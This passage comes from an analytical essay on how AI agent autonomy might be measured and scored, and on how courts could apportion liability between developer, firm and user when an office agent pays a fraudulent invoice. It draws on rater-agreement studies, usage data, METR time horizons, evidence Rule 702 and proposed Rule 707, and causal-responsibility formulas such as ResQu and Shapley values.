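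An agent's settings can also overstate human oversight. An agent set to ask for human input after every step may still continue after a delay if its developer has set up an automatic reply. In another common design, one sub-agent talks to the user while several others work without asking anyone. Someone who checked only the setting would conclude that a human was in the loop in both cases.

The office agent would get the middle grade for actions because it pays suppliers through a preset tool. A coding agent that writes practice programs inside a container would get the highest grade, although it is much less likely to cause a $100,000 loss. Cihon and colleagues acknowledge that an agent's impact also depends on what people use it for, which the framework's settings don't show.

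### What the raters agreed on

Three researchers graded ten AutoGen applications. Their overall agreement was 0.64 on Fleiss's kappa, which measures agreement among three or more raters. Cihon and colleagues describe this level of agreement as substantial. Agreement was highest for orchestration (0.67) and human in the loop (0.65), lower for environment (0.60) and observability (0.47), and lowest for actions (0.30).

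The raters agreed on actions more often than the kappa of 0.30 suggests. Eight of the ten applications ended up with the highest grade for actions and two with the middle grade. If the individual raters' grades followed the same pattern, two raters would match by chance 68 percent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), and a kappa of 0.30 would mean they matched about 78 percent of the time (0.68 + 0.30 × 0.32). The same calculation for human in the loop gives about 84 percent, so the difference in plain agreement is much smaller than the difference between the two kappas.

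Even so, disagreement between two experts about one application in five is a problem for a court, because the disputed applications are the ones most likely to need an expert. Cihon and colleagues found actions hard to grade when developers had made their own tools or added a second framework, and the environment hard to grade when an agent in a container might reach other systems through their programming interfaces. The office agent presents both difficulties, since its payment tool is custom-made and connects to a bank. Each side could probably find a competent expert who would give the grade it wanted.

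The raters' final grades are also sometimes hard to follow. Cihon and colleagues report that in two applications, Dream Team and GraphRAG_Ollama, one sub-agent involves a human and the others don't. That mixture should earn the middle grade for human in the loop, but in the published results Dream Team has the highest grade and GraphRAG_Ollama the lowest. They also state in the discussion that no application received the lower grade for observability, but they list five that did in the results. These discrepancies may have good explanations, but an opposing lawyer would ask for them.

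More raters and clearer instructions would fix some of this, and ten applications are too few to estimate kappa precisely. Cihon and colleagues raise the harder question of whether an agent that asks for approval after each mouse click is less autonomous than one that asks only after trying several search tools. They suggest the answer might depend on which actions need approval. For the office agent, one approval just before the money is sent matters more than fifty approvals of mouse clicks.

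### Adding help until the agent passes

Feng and colleagues accept code inspection as a preliminary step but object that it misses how the agent and the user interact. They propose an "assisted evaluation", which measures how much help an agent needs to do its job. A standby user, either a person or another AI system, helps the agent during the test and records that help.

The tester first chooses a pass mark and runs the agent on the tasks with no help. If it reaches that mark on all the main tasks, it is at level 5. If it fails, the standby user acts as an approver, for example by giving or refusing permission, and the agent tries again. The next round adds the advice a consultant would give, and so on down the five user roles until the agent passes. The tester then determines the level from the help the agent needed. An agent at level 1 would need five rounds, so Feng and colleagues suggest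 starting at the level the tester expects and moving up or down. They present the method as an early idea and give no results.

Suppose a tester gives the same invoices, some of them fraudulent, to two versions of the office agent that differ only in their language model. The invented figures below are the percentages of invoices that each version handles correctly.

| Help available | Older model | Newer model |
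|---|---|---|
| None (level 5) | 82% | 96% |
| Approvals (level 4) | 91% | 98% |
| Approvals and advice (level 3) | 96% | 99% |
| Shared work (level 2) | 99% | 99.5% |

The older version is at level 5 with a pass mark of 80 percent, level 4 at 90 percent, level 3 at 95 percent, and level 2 at 98 percent. Feng and colleagues leave the choice of pass mark, T, open, and nothing about autonomy favors one value over another. A developer who wanted a low level could argue for a strict pass mark, which would also look responsible.

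The level also depends on capability. With a pass mark of 95 percent, replacing the older model with the newer one moves the agent from level 3 to level 5, even though its permissions and its user's job stay the same. This is a problem for Feng and colleagues' main argument that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability. Their test does respond to design, because an agent that must wait for approval can't finish a task alone. But a low level may mean either that the developer restricted the agent or that the agent isn't very capable.

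This could matter a great deal in a lawsuit. Suppose the bookkeeping firm runs the older version with approval switched off, so it pays every invoice without consulting anyone and gets 18 percent of them wrong. With a 95 percent pass mark, its level is still 3, because the level measures how much help it needs to do well. If a rule made users share the loss at level 3, the firm's employee would bear part of it even though the firm never let the employee help.

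The test may be better at showing how much supervision the firm owed. If the developer had told the firm that the agent needed a consultant to reach 95 percent, running it without one would be good evidence of carelessness. Edelman's formula for comparing fault requires a figure for the care each party owed, and an assisted evaluation could help supply it. Setting the pass mark would then mean deciding how much risk is acceptable, which courts and regulators already do.

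### What records of use show

An expert can inspect an agent's code and test the agent before anyone uses it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) instead uses data from millions of real interactions with the company's models. Some come from Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow a whole session. Others come from the interface that outside companies use to build their own products on the models. Anthropic analyzes these one tool call at a time, such as running a program or sending an email, because it cannot reliably link the calls into sessions.

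The simplest measure is the length of a turn in Claude Code, from when Claude starts working until it finishes or asks a question, or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. At the 99.9th percentile, turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. The rise was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic doubts that capability alone explains it.

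Anthropic acknowledges that turn length is a rough measure of autonomy. A faster model finishes the same work in a shorter turn, and Anthropic offers a mode that produces output 2.5 times as fast. This mode could cut a 45-minute turn to as little as 18 minutes without anyone supervising the agent more closely.

Two other measures, manual approvals and interruptions, conflict as users gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any manual approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40 percent, so a score based on approvals would show autonomy rising. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users, so a score based on interruptions would show autonomy falling. Anthropic thinks people switch from checking each step to watching the work and intervening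 when something goes wrong.

Anthropic also asked Claude to rate the autonomy of 998,481 tool calls from 1 to 10. A low score means the agent appeared to be following explicit instructions, and a high score means it appeared to be operating independently. When the company averaged the scores within groups of similar calls, trading cryptocurrency for profit scored 7.7, sending meeting reminders 7.6, and retrieving patients' medical records 3.2.

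Anthropic set no fixed criteria for each score and relied on Claude's general judgment, so it calls the scores "comparative indicators rather than precise measurements". Readers can reasonably conclude that the trading agents acted more independently than the medical ones on average, but not that they were 2.4 times as independent or that one particular trade deserves a 7.7.

Claude could judge each call only from its immediate context. Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real or simulated, or whether a customer had a person review the agent's work later. If the bookkeeping firm's employee approved payments in the firm's own banking software, the office agent might score high on autonomy even though no money could move without the employee's approval. Anthropic checked a sample by hand and found that Claude was nearly always right when it judged that a call had no human involvement.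 But Claude sometimes found involvement where there was none, which could make an agent seem less autonomous than it was.

Anthropic's main conclusion is that the model, the user and the product jointly produce an agent's autonomy. The model, Claude, limits it by stopping to ask questions, which it does more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The product, Claude Code, asks for approval of each action by default, and the user can extend the agent's autonomy by turning on automatic approval. Anthropic therefore infers that tests before release cannot fully describe how autonomous an agent will be.

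A high score doesn't show who was responsible for the agent's autonomy. Two firms' payment agents might both score 8, one because the firm bought an agent that never asks for approval, and the other because an employee switched approval off against instructions. The developer's share of responsibility should probably be larger in the first case. A court could use the records behind the score to determine which case it had.

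Few outsiders could assemble as many such records as a later Anthropic study, which used about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people. If a developer's own model also scores the records, the developer controls both the evidence and how it is measured.

### A long time horizon is not independence

The best-known number in discussions of agents is the "time horizon" published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It measures the length of tasks an agent can complete at a given success rate, based on how long they take human experts. It is easily mistaken for the time an agent can work alone. Cihon and colleagues include METR's task lengths in a comparison of autonomy levels, which puts day-long tasks at level 4, alongside cars that need no human to take over.

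Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains the calculation. METR first records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks. It then runs a model on the tasks and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. If t is the time a person needs and h is the horizon, the curve can be written as

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β),

where β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance of success is one-half. A model with a 12-hour horizon therefore succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a person 12 hours. If β is 1, it succeeds 80 percent of the time on three-hour tasks and 20 percent of the time on 48-hour tasks.

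The formula uses the time a person takes to do a task and the model's success rate. It doesn't include whether anyone supervised the model or how long the model ran. A model might take ten minutes to finish a task that takes a person five hours. One bookkeeping firm could use a model with a very long horizon and approve every payment, while another could let a much weaker model pay bills unsupervised all weekend.

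For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic compared METR's horizon estimate of nearly five hours with the length of turns in Claude Code, which was about 42 minutes at the 99.9th percentile. The company cautions against comparing the figures directly, since the first measures difficulty and the second measures elapsed time, but it takes them as a sign that people give models less freedom than the models could handle.

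Horizons on METR's original chart doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If a liability rule measured autonomy by the horizon, and developers upgraded an agent's model at that pace, the agent's measured autonomy would double every four months even if its users supervised it exactly as before.

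The estimates for individual models are also uncertain, and models' capabilities are getting harder to measure, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. She explains that the tests contained few very long tasks and that some of the human times were guesses. In a reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found the doubling time robust, but calculated that a plausible systematic error in the human times could move a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 either way, which would put a 12-hour horizon between about 5 and 28 hours.

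METR (2026) also points out that, because the curve has only two parameters, better results on tasks a model usually fails can lower its estimated 80 percent horizon. A firm choosing an agent to pay bills cares far more about how the agent performs on easy tasks than on tasks it completes half the time.

Horizons are still relevant to a lawsuit as evidence of capability, since a firm that gave an agent work far beyond its horizon was probably careless. But the kind of work also matters, because models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding, according to Newsroom America. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Deciding whether a supplier's new bank details look suspicious may be closer to these judgment tasks than to coding.

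### Newer scores count different things

Several papers from 2026 propose scores that don't depend on capability. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), which deals with supply chains, combines how often an agent acts on its own initiative with how much control it has over decisions into a score from 0 to 1. The paper states that the score doesn't measure intelligence or the quality of decisions. The framework calculates the score while the agent is running, because language models behave unpredictably and new tasks come up. Of the recent proposals, this one comes closest to what a court would want, which is a measurement of the agent's autonomy at the time of the harm.

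*Recursive Governance* (2026) rates autonomy from 1 to 5 as part of a larger risk score. At level 1, a person must approve every action; at level 2, the agent goes ahead unless someone objects in time; at level 3, a person reviews the logs daily; and at level 5, nobody reviews individual actions. The bookkeeping firm's agent, whose user approves every payment, would be at or near level 1. The same agent is at level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale, even though that scale also runs from 1 to 5 and defines its levels by human oversight.

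Activity counts look more objective. *Intelligence Impact Quotient (IIQ)* (2026) starts from the number of steps an agent takes without user intervention and the hours it actively runs:

u = ω₁ × steps + ω₂ × hours.

It adds up these amounts over a period, giving less weight to repeated workflows, to get a total U. It then converts the total into a multiplier, A = 1 + γ ln(1 + U), so that very long runs don't dominate. Doubling U from 100 to 200 adds only about 0.69γ to the multiplier. The weights ω₁, ω₂ and γ and the use of a logarithm are all choices.

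This is a sensible way to measure how much an organization gets out of AI, but it would work badly for assigning liability. An agent that splits one payment into ten small steps gets ten times the credit for steps. Repetitive work, such as paying the same suppliers every day, counts for less, even though the fraudulent invoice got through because it looked like part of that routine.

*AI-Native Autonomous Infrastructure (ANAI)* (2026) combines four components into an index from 0 to 1 that measures the transfer of decision-making from people to AI across a whole infrastructure. Presgraves rates each system once for its behavior during a task and once for its behavior when nobody has asked it to do anything, and keeps the two ratings separate. Separate ratings could be useful if an agent caused harm overnight while its user believed it was idle, as long as the court knew which rating it needed.

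### Whether a US court would admit the score

Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party calling an expert witness in an American federal court must show that the testimony will probably help the jury, that it rests on sufficient facts, and that the expert has applied reliable methods reliably to the case. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested that judges might consider whether anyone has tested the method or subjected it to peer review, what its known or potential error rate is, whether standards control its use, and whether specialists generally accept it. Some state courts, which hear many injury and business cases, still rely mainly on general acceptance.

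Code inspection would do reasonably well on some of these points. Another expert can repeat it, the settings that decide each grade are public, and Cihon and colleagues published their agreement figures, including the low ones. An error rate is harder to supply. Kappa measures whether raters agree, and three raters can agree on a wrong grade. Calculating how often they are wrong would require the correct grade for each agent, and there is no independent way to find it. Anthropic could check Claude's judgments about human involvement by hand because a person either took part or didn't, but no similar fact makes a score of 7 correct and a 6 incorrect.

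General acceptance is the weakest point. *Beyond Tools and Persons* (2026) calls for a scale of general computational autonomy modeled on J3016, which implies that the field doesn't have one yet. If an expert rated the office agent at level 4, an opponent could cite *Recursive Governance* to rate it at about level 1. A judge might admit both ratings and let the jury choose, but that seems unlikely to help the jury.

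A court could exclude some scores solely because the expert had not applied the method reliably to the case. An average over a million tool calls is weak evidence about one payment, and a grade for the agent's standard code is of little use if the firm had changed the settings. The expert can overcome this objection more easily than the lack of acceptance, by examining the firm's own installation and logs.

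A score assigned by a model can also reach court without an expert to explain it. Judge Furman, who chairs the federal judiciary's advisory committee on evidence, explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that Rule 702 already applies if an expert relies on the score, but that there is a gap when nobody calls an expert. Suppose the firm's office manager testifies that a monitoring program gave the payment an autonomy score of 9. The manager doesn't know how the program works, and the lawyers can't cross-examine the program.

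The committee proposed Rule 707 to fill this gap. The first version, reproduced in UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, would have required "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert to meet the standards of Rule 702 if those standards would apply to a human witness giving the same evidence. Many commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. The committee's revised draft covers only artificial intelligence, requires notice to the other side, and ordinarily requires an expert to explain the system. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests that show a low error rate.

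Neither version is in force. The advisory committee declined to advance the rule in May 2026, and in June the committee above it sent the rule back for more study, according to the law firm Proskauer. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* describes a symposium that the advisory committee scheduled for October on whether the rule was needed. By November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were slowly moving toward shelving the project.

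The law professor Jeffrey Bellin has suggested treating statements by AI systems as hearsay. Courts generally don't let a witness repeat what another person said outside court, and they could use the same framework to decide when a witness may repeat what an AI system "told" them. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) reproduces his abstract. The proposal would exclude the office manager's testimony but still allow some AI statements.

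The draft note to Rule 707 is still a useful guide to what a careful judge might ask about a model's autonomy score. It recommends considering whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, whether independent evaluators have had access to it, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output. Anthropic's scores would have trouble meeting these criteria because, although the company validated them against internal data where it could, privacy rules prevented it from inspecting the underlying customer data by hand. Relying on a model can go badly even with an expert on the stand. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* describes this happening to a witness who used ChatGPT to help write a report in a multimillion-dollar lawsuit.

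A lawyer in the invoice case would probably do better to leave out the score. An expert could testify that the agent asked for approval before every payment, that its one-line summary left out the change of bank details, and that the user typically had four seconds to decide. The other side can check each of these facts against the code and the logs, and nobody has to agree on a definition of autonomy first.

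## The view that each party's causal share can be calculated

A court that has the firm's settings and approval logs could skip the autonomy score and calculate how much each party contributed to the loss. If the contributions were percentages, the court wouldn't need a rule for converting a level or a score into damages. Researchers have mainly tried information theory, which can measure how far a person's decisions depart from what would be predicted from the machine's output, and counterfactual reasoning, which can show how the outcome would have changed if someone had acted differently.

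### How much a person adds to the machine's output

The ResQu model, by Douer and Meyer, divides causal responsibility between a person and a machine. Call the machine's output Y and the action finally taken Z. The person's share is

H(Z given Y) ÷ H(Z),

where H is entropy, a measure of how hard something is to predict. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain event has an entropy of 0. The bottom of the fraction is the uncertainty about the action before anyone sees the machine's output, and the top is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If the output settles what will happen, the person's share is 0. If it is no help in predicting the action, the share is 1.

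Douer and Meyer applied the formula to a weapon that detects objects and classifies each one as a target or not. An operator with a separate source of information then decides whether to engage. One object in five is a target, and both the machine and the operator sometimes misclassify objects. They assume that the operator is rational and knows how reliable the machine is. Once the machine is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, the operator's share falls below 20 percent, and at three times as good it is close to 0. The share falls this far, even though the operator makes every final decision, because a rational person with poor information will nearly always follow a machine with much better information.

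The share is the same whether the weapon waits for authorization or fires unless the operator stops it, because the operator has the same information either way and the model does not include time pressure. *Recursive Governance* puts those two arrangements at different levels of autonomy.

The operator's share can rise again if the designers and the operator disagree about how bad each kind of mistake is. When the machine is three times as good as the operator, a large disagreement raises the share from less than 10 percent to between 40 and 50 percent, because the operator has reason to discount recommendations that reflect someone else's priorities. Something similar could happen at the bookkeeping firm if the developer tuned the agent to avoid late payments while the firm worried more about fraud.

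### The formula measures unpredictability

Suppose the office agent proposes payment for half of all invoices. The user approves 95 percent of those proposals and pays no other invoices. When the agent proposes nothing, the outcome is certain. When it proposes a payment, the user's decision has an entropy of 0.286 bits, so the average remaining uncertainty is half that, or 0.143 bits. The firm pays 47.5 percent of all invoices, which makes H(Z) 0.998 bits. The user's share is 0.143 ÷ 0.998, or about 14 percent. The table repeats the calculation for users with other habits.

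| What the user does with the agent's proposals | H(Z given Y) | H(Z) | User's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves all of them | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| Rejects only the 1% that are fraudulent | 0.040 | 1.000 | 4% |
| Rejects 5% | 0.143 | 0.998 | 14% |
| Tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.811 | 62% |

The user's share depends on how unpredictable the user is, regardless of how careful they are. The user who tosses a coin has by far the largest share, while a user who catches every fraud without delaying any genuine payments has only 4 percent. The 14 percent in the third row is the same whether the user rejects the right payments or picks them at random.

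The full version of the formula gives an even odder result for the careful user, because it attributes to the machine everything the agent detected as well as what it recommended. Suppose the agent recorded every change of bank details but did nothing about it, and the user rejected exactly the payments with changed details. The user's decisions could then be predicted from the agent's records, so the careful user's share would be 0, while the coin tosser's would still be 62 percent.

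A user who approves everything without looking also has a share of 0. If damages followed this number, the easiest way for a user to avoid liability would be to stop checking.

Douer and Meyer offer the model mainly as a tool for comparing designs and policies, and it works better for that. In their weapons example, the person is rational and departs from the machine's recommendation only because of independent information, so a low share indicates that the person adds little. If the bookkeeping firm had calculated that its approver's share was close to 0, it would have known that the approval step gave its clients almost no protection. A court could fairly hold that against the firm, whatever the court decided about the user.

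The formula also divides responsibility only between the user and the machine, and the machine cannot pay damages. If the user's share is 14 percent, a court would still have to split the machine's 86 percent between the developer and the firm.

### People who take on more than their share

Real people don't always rely on a machine as much as they should. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the model on 60 students who played quality inspectors. Each student saw a rectangle and had to decide from its length whether it was intact or defective, with help from a red or green light. The lengths of intact and defective items overlapped, and the experimenters made the task harder for some students by increasing the overlap. They also varied the accuracy of the light.

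| Student's own ability | Accuracy of the light | Predicted share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 69% | 77% |
| Low | High | 12% | 46% |
| High | Low | 87% | 85% |
| High | High | 47% | 60% |

The predictions were fairly good except when weak students had an accurate light. Those students should have followed the light almost every time, but they overestimated their own judgment and took on nearly four times the predicted share. A second experiment with 30 students gave almost the same result, with a share of 43 percent compared to a predicted 12 percent.

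The weak students would have done better by ignoring the rectangles and obeying the light, so their large share was a sign of poor decisions. If a student was better than the light, a large share would be a sign of good decisions. A court that saw only "46 percent" could not tell whether the person had decided well or poorly.

Douer, Redlich and Meyer (2019) applied the formula at an Israeli cheese factory in *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker*. When a sensor reports that a milk container is empty, the control-room operator presses a button that flushes it with detergent. About once a month, one of the 30 sensors fails and reports that a full container is empty. An alert is still correct 99.975 percent of the time.

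An operator who suspects a false alarm can walk over and check the container. Checking takes 15 minutes and costs the factory 750 shekels if the container is empty, while flushing a full container costs about 5,040 shekels. Even when the operator remembers the container as full, the chance that it is empty is 99.8 percent, so the cheapest policy is to flush at every alert. An operator who follows that policy adds nothing to the sensor's output, so the operator's calculated share is 0.

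In one scenario, the shift supervisor had filled the container half an hour before the alert but was out of the room when the alert came. The operator flushed the container and ruined 2,000 liters of milk. The supervisor and senior managers held the operator fully responsible. Douer and colleagues treat their five respondents' answers as anecdotal.

The managers had a point that the calculation leaves out. The operator could have called the supervisor, who would have known at once that something was wrong because a container normally lasts four hours. The share of 0 is an average over all the alerts an ideal operator would handle, so it doesn't settle whether this operator should have called that morning.

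### From an average to a single payment

In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023), Douer and Meyer accept that the entropy formula cannot describe a single past event, because one event doesn't reveal how often each outcome occurs. Their opening example is the Swiss bank UBS, which lost more than $2 billion to a trader's unauthorized deals in 2011 after failing to act on a warning from its risk systems. The chief executive resigned, and whether that was fair depends partly on how many false warnings such systems produce.

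They propose two measures for single events. One estimates how much of the information behind a decision came from the person. It compares three estimates of the probability that there is a problem: one from the machine's output alone, one from the person's own observation alone, and one that combines them correctly. If D is the distance between two estimates, the person's share of the information is

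D(combined, machine) ÷ [D(combined, machine) + D(combined, person)].

The other measure is how reasonable the person's action was. It compares the action's expected payoff with that of the best available action, which scores 100 percent.

In Douer and Meyer's example, a detector flags an item as a problem, and the flag alone puts the chance of a problem at 72 percent. The person's own observation alone would put it at 1 percent. Combining the two correctly gives 8 percent, which is much closer to the person's estimate, so the person supplied 79 percent of the information. The person ignored the flag, which turned out to be right. The decision still scores 100 percent for reasonableness, because ignoring the flag had an expected payoff of 7.6 points, against −8.4 for acting on it. A court would probably agree that someone can contribute most of a decision and be wrong without being at fault.

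In the invoice case, the user saw only the agent's one-line summary and could only adopt the agent's estimate, so the user's share of the information is 0. Whether clicking "approve" was reasonable depends on what else the user could have done. Suppose a call to the supplier would have cost $5 and exposed the fraud. If one such payment in 100,000 is fraudulent, the expected loss on a $100,000 payment is $1 and the call isn't worth making. If the rate is one in 1,000, the expected loss is $100 and the user should have called.

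This is close to how a court would think about carelessness, but the percentage is unreliable. The formula uses the exponential of each payoff, so the score changes with the unit of measurement. In one of Douer and Meyer's cases, the slightly worse of two actions scores 78 percent. If the payoffs were in dollars, converting them to dimes would lower that score to about 9 percent. A court could still rely on the formula to show which action was better, because the conversion doesn't change that.

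### Counting what would have had to change

Courts often ask whether the harm would have happened without a particular act. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn this question into a number by counting how many other things would have to change before the act made a difference. If the smallest such number is k, the act's degree of responsibility is

1 ÷ (k + 1).

An act that could not have made a difference under any suitable set of changes is not a cause, and its degree is 0.

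Suppose a candidate wins an election 11–0. One voter's choice becomes decisive only if five others switch sides, so k is 5 and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, every winning vote is already decisive, so k is 0 and each of those six voters has a degree of 1.

These degrees add up to 11/6 in the first election and to 6 in the second, so they are not shares of a whole. Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. Chockler (2016) reports in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* that the measure roughly matches how people allocate responsibility, but a jury needs percentages that add up to 100.

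Two versions of the invoice case show how the measure works with three parties. In the first, the agent missed the changed bank details, the firm had switched off its bank's account-name check, and the user didn't open the invoice. Avoiding any one of these faults would have stopped the payment, so the developer, the firm and the user each have a degree of 1.

In the second version, the agent again missed the changed details. The firm kept no list of suppliers' verified phone numbers, and the user never called suppliers. A phone check required both the list and the call, so either fault alone was enough to prevent it. The developer's degree is still 1. The firm's fault would have mattered only if one other thing had changed, the user's willingness to call, so the firm's degree is 1/2. The user's is 1/2 for the same reason.

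In the second version, both parties would escape liability if a court asked only whether the loss would have happened anyway. The firm can argue that the user wouldn't have called, and the user can argue that there was no number to call. The legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test avoids this by treating a fault as a cause if it was a necessary element of some set of conditions sufficient for the harm. The developer's and the firm's faults were together sufficient, and the firm's was necessary to that set. Chockler and Halpern's definition also counts both parties' faults as causes. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares the two approaches.

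Degrees of responsibility do not reflect how much each party did. Chockler and Halpern imagine two people who dump 900 and 100 pounds of garbage on a porch that can hold 999. The basic measure gives both the same degree of responsibility, though many people would hold the first more responsible. Chockler and Halpern suggest giving each act a weight. Pounds are an obvious choice for garbage, but no such unit exists for comparing a missing phone list with a poorly tested model.

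### Shares that add up

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides a total among the parties who produced it. To apply it to a loss, an analyst adds the parties' faults one at a time, in every possible order. In each order, one fault turns a harmless situation into a loss. A party's share is the fraction of orders in which its fault does this.

Three faults can occur in six orders. If the loss requires all three, the last one completes it. Each fault comes last in two of the six orders, so each party's share is 1/3.

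In the version with the phone list, the loss occurs only if the developer and at least one of the other two parties are at fault. The three faults can be added in six orders. In four of them the developer's fault comes second or third, and it completes the conditions for the loss. In the other two it comes first, and the conditions are completed by the firm's fault in one order and the user's in the other. The shares are therefore 2/3 for the developer and 1/6 each for the firm and the user.

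| Facts | Measure | Developer | Firm | User | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three faults necessary | Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| All three faults necessary | Shapley value | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Developer's fault plus either of the others | Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Developer's fault plus either of the others | Shapley value | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |

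A court could convert the Shapley values directly into damages. In the second version, the developer would owe about $66,700, and the firm and the user about $16,700 each. Under this method, parties whose faults played interchangeable roles always pay the same amount.

But some of its results would be hard to defend to a jury. Suppose the user in the second version had been willing to call suppliers. Only the developer and the firm would then be at fault. Both faults would be necessary for the loss, so each company would bear half of it. The user's carelessness therefore cuts the firm's share from 1/2 to 1/6 and raises the developer's from 1/2 to 2/3, although neither company did anything differently.

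The shares also depend on how the court counts the parties. If different companies had built the model and the agent, and both had made necessary errors, the first version would have four faults, and the user's share would fall from 1/3 to 1/4. A developer might try to reduce its share by arguing that each of its suppliers was a separate party.

Most importantly for apportionment, a Shapley value does not reflect how bad each fault was. A tired user's lapse and a developer's deliberate decision to skip fraud tests each receive 1/3 if both were necessary. A Shapley value could therefore help assess only one of the Restatement's two factors, the strength of the causal connection.

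### Adding probability

Precautions rarely work every time, so it is often impossible to know whether one would have prevented a particular loss. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, extend the Shapley value to such cases. In their example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction and crash because neither brakes. Braking would have failed to stop the first car with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6.

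Mu and Najib calculate, for each group of cars, the probability of a crash if that group sticks to its actual behavior while the other cars do their best to avoid one.

- If neither car brakes, the probability is 1.
- If only the second car brakes, it is 0.6.
- If only the first car brakes, it is 0.2.
- If both brake, it is 0.2 × 0.6, or 0.12.

The first car's failure to brake raises the probability from 0.12 to 0.6 if the second car brakes, and from 0.2 to 1 if it doesn't. These increases, 0.48 and 0.8, average 0.64. The same calculation gives the second car 0.24. The two values add up to 0.88, and the remaining 0.12 is the risk nobody could have removed.

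The same numbers could apply to the stolen payment. Suppose the developer had a fraud filter that misses 20 percent of fake invoices, the firm had a phone check that misses 60 percent, and neither used its precaution. The developer would owe $64,000, the firm would owe $24,000, and the client would bear the remaining $12,000. If the court instead scaled up the first two shares to cover the full loss, the developer would owe about $72,700 and the firm about $27,300.

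The party with the better precaution pays more, which makes sense because it gave up the better chance to prevent the loss. But this can favor a developer that never built a good precaution. If the developer's filter had been as poor as the phone check, missing 60 percent of fakes, its share would have fallen from $64,000 to $32,000 and the firm's would have risen from $24,000 to $32,000. To avoid this result, the court would have to base the calculation on the filter the developer should have had, which means first making a judgment about the standard of care.

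### Adding what each party should have known

Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which depends on what a party knew. It is the degree of responsibility that the party could have expected beforehand, averaged over the situations it considered possible. In their example, only one of the ten marksmen in a firing squad has live bullets, and nobody knows which one. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

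A court can replace what a party knew with what it should have known. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, a doctor prescribes a drug without knowing it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies. The doctor's degree of blame is 0 given what the doctor believed, but high if the doctor should have read the literature and taken the patient's blood pressure.

They also show how the calculation can produce a sum of money. In their example, Joe sprays his cornfield with insecticide, which raises a neighbor's chance of catching a cold from 20 to 30 percent. The neighbor catches one, and it costs $300. Of every 30 people who catch a cold under these conditions, 20 would have caught one anyway, so Joe's degree of blame is 1/3 and the damage attributable to him is $100. If a developer's carelessness had raised the share of fake invoices that get through from 20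 to 30 percent, the same reasoning would make the developer responsible for a third of the stolen $100,000.

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, apply a standard of expected knowledge to systems in which an AI model decides the easy cases and passes the doubtful ones to a person. They sort each error by whether the model flagged the case and whether a person working alone would have made the same mistake. If the model flagged the case, the person who got it wrong is responsible. If it didn't, the AI and whoever designed the flagging mechanism are responsible, even when a person would have made the same mistake.

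Qi and colleagues tested this on a set of 5,863 chest X-rays, using a weaker image model as the AI and a stronger one in place of a doctor. The combined system made 158 errors. The stronger model was responsible for 2 of them. In another 73, it would have been right if the weaker model had referred the case to it. In the remaining 83, the weaker model should have referred the case, but the stronger one would also have been wrong.

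The method departs from causation in those 83 errors. Asking for help would have changed nothing, but Qi and colleagues still assign responsibility because a trustworthy system would have asked. That may be a good rule, and it would suit an office agent that should have flagged new bank details. But the rule is about duties, and it produces categories instead of percentages.

Qi and colleagues object to Shapley values because a party that contributes more to a task may receive more of the blame. The objection is strong if the inputs to the calculation are actions. The user's click was necessary for every payment the firm made, so the user would bear part of every loss, including losses that even a careful person couldn't have prevented. If the inputs are faults instead, someone who did most of the work without a mistake has a share of 0. But the formula can't determine what counts as a fault,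 so someone has to decide that first.

They also mention a framework by Franklin and colleagues that relates responsibility to nine factors, including autonomy, capability, knowledge and role. The framework has no formula for combining them.

### What a court would need, and who has it

With three parties there are only eight combinations of faults to consider, so the arithmetic is easy. The inputs are much harder to get.

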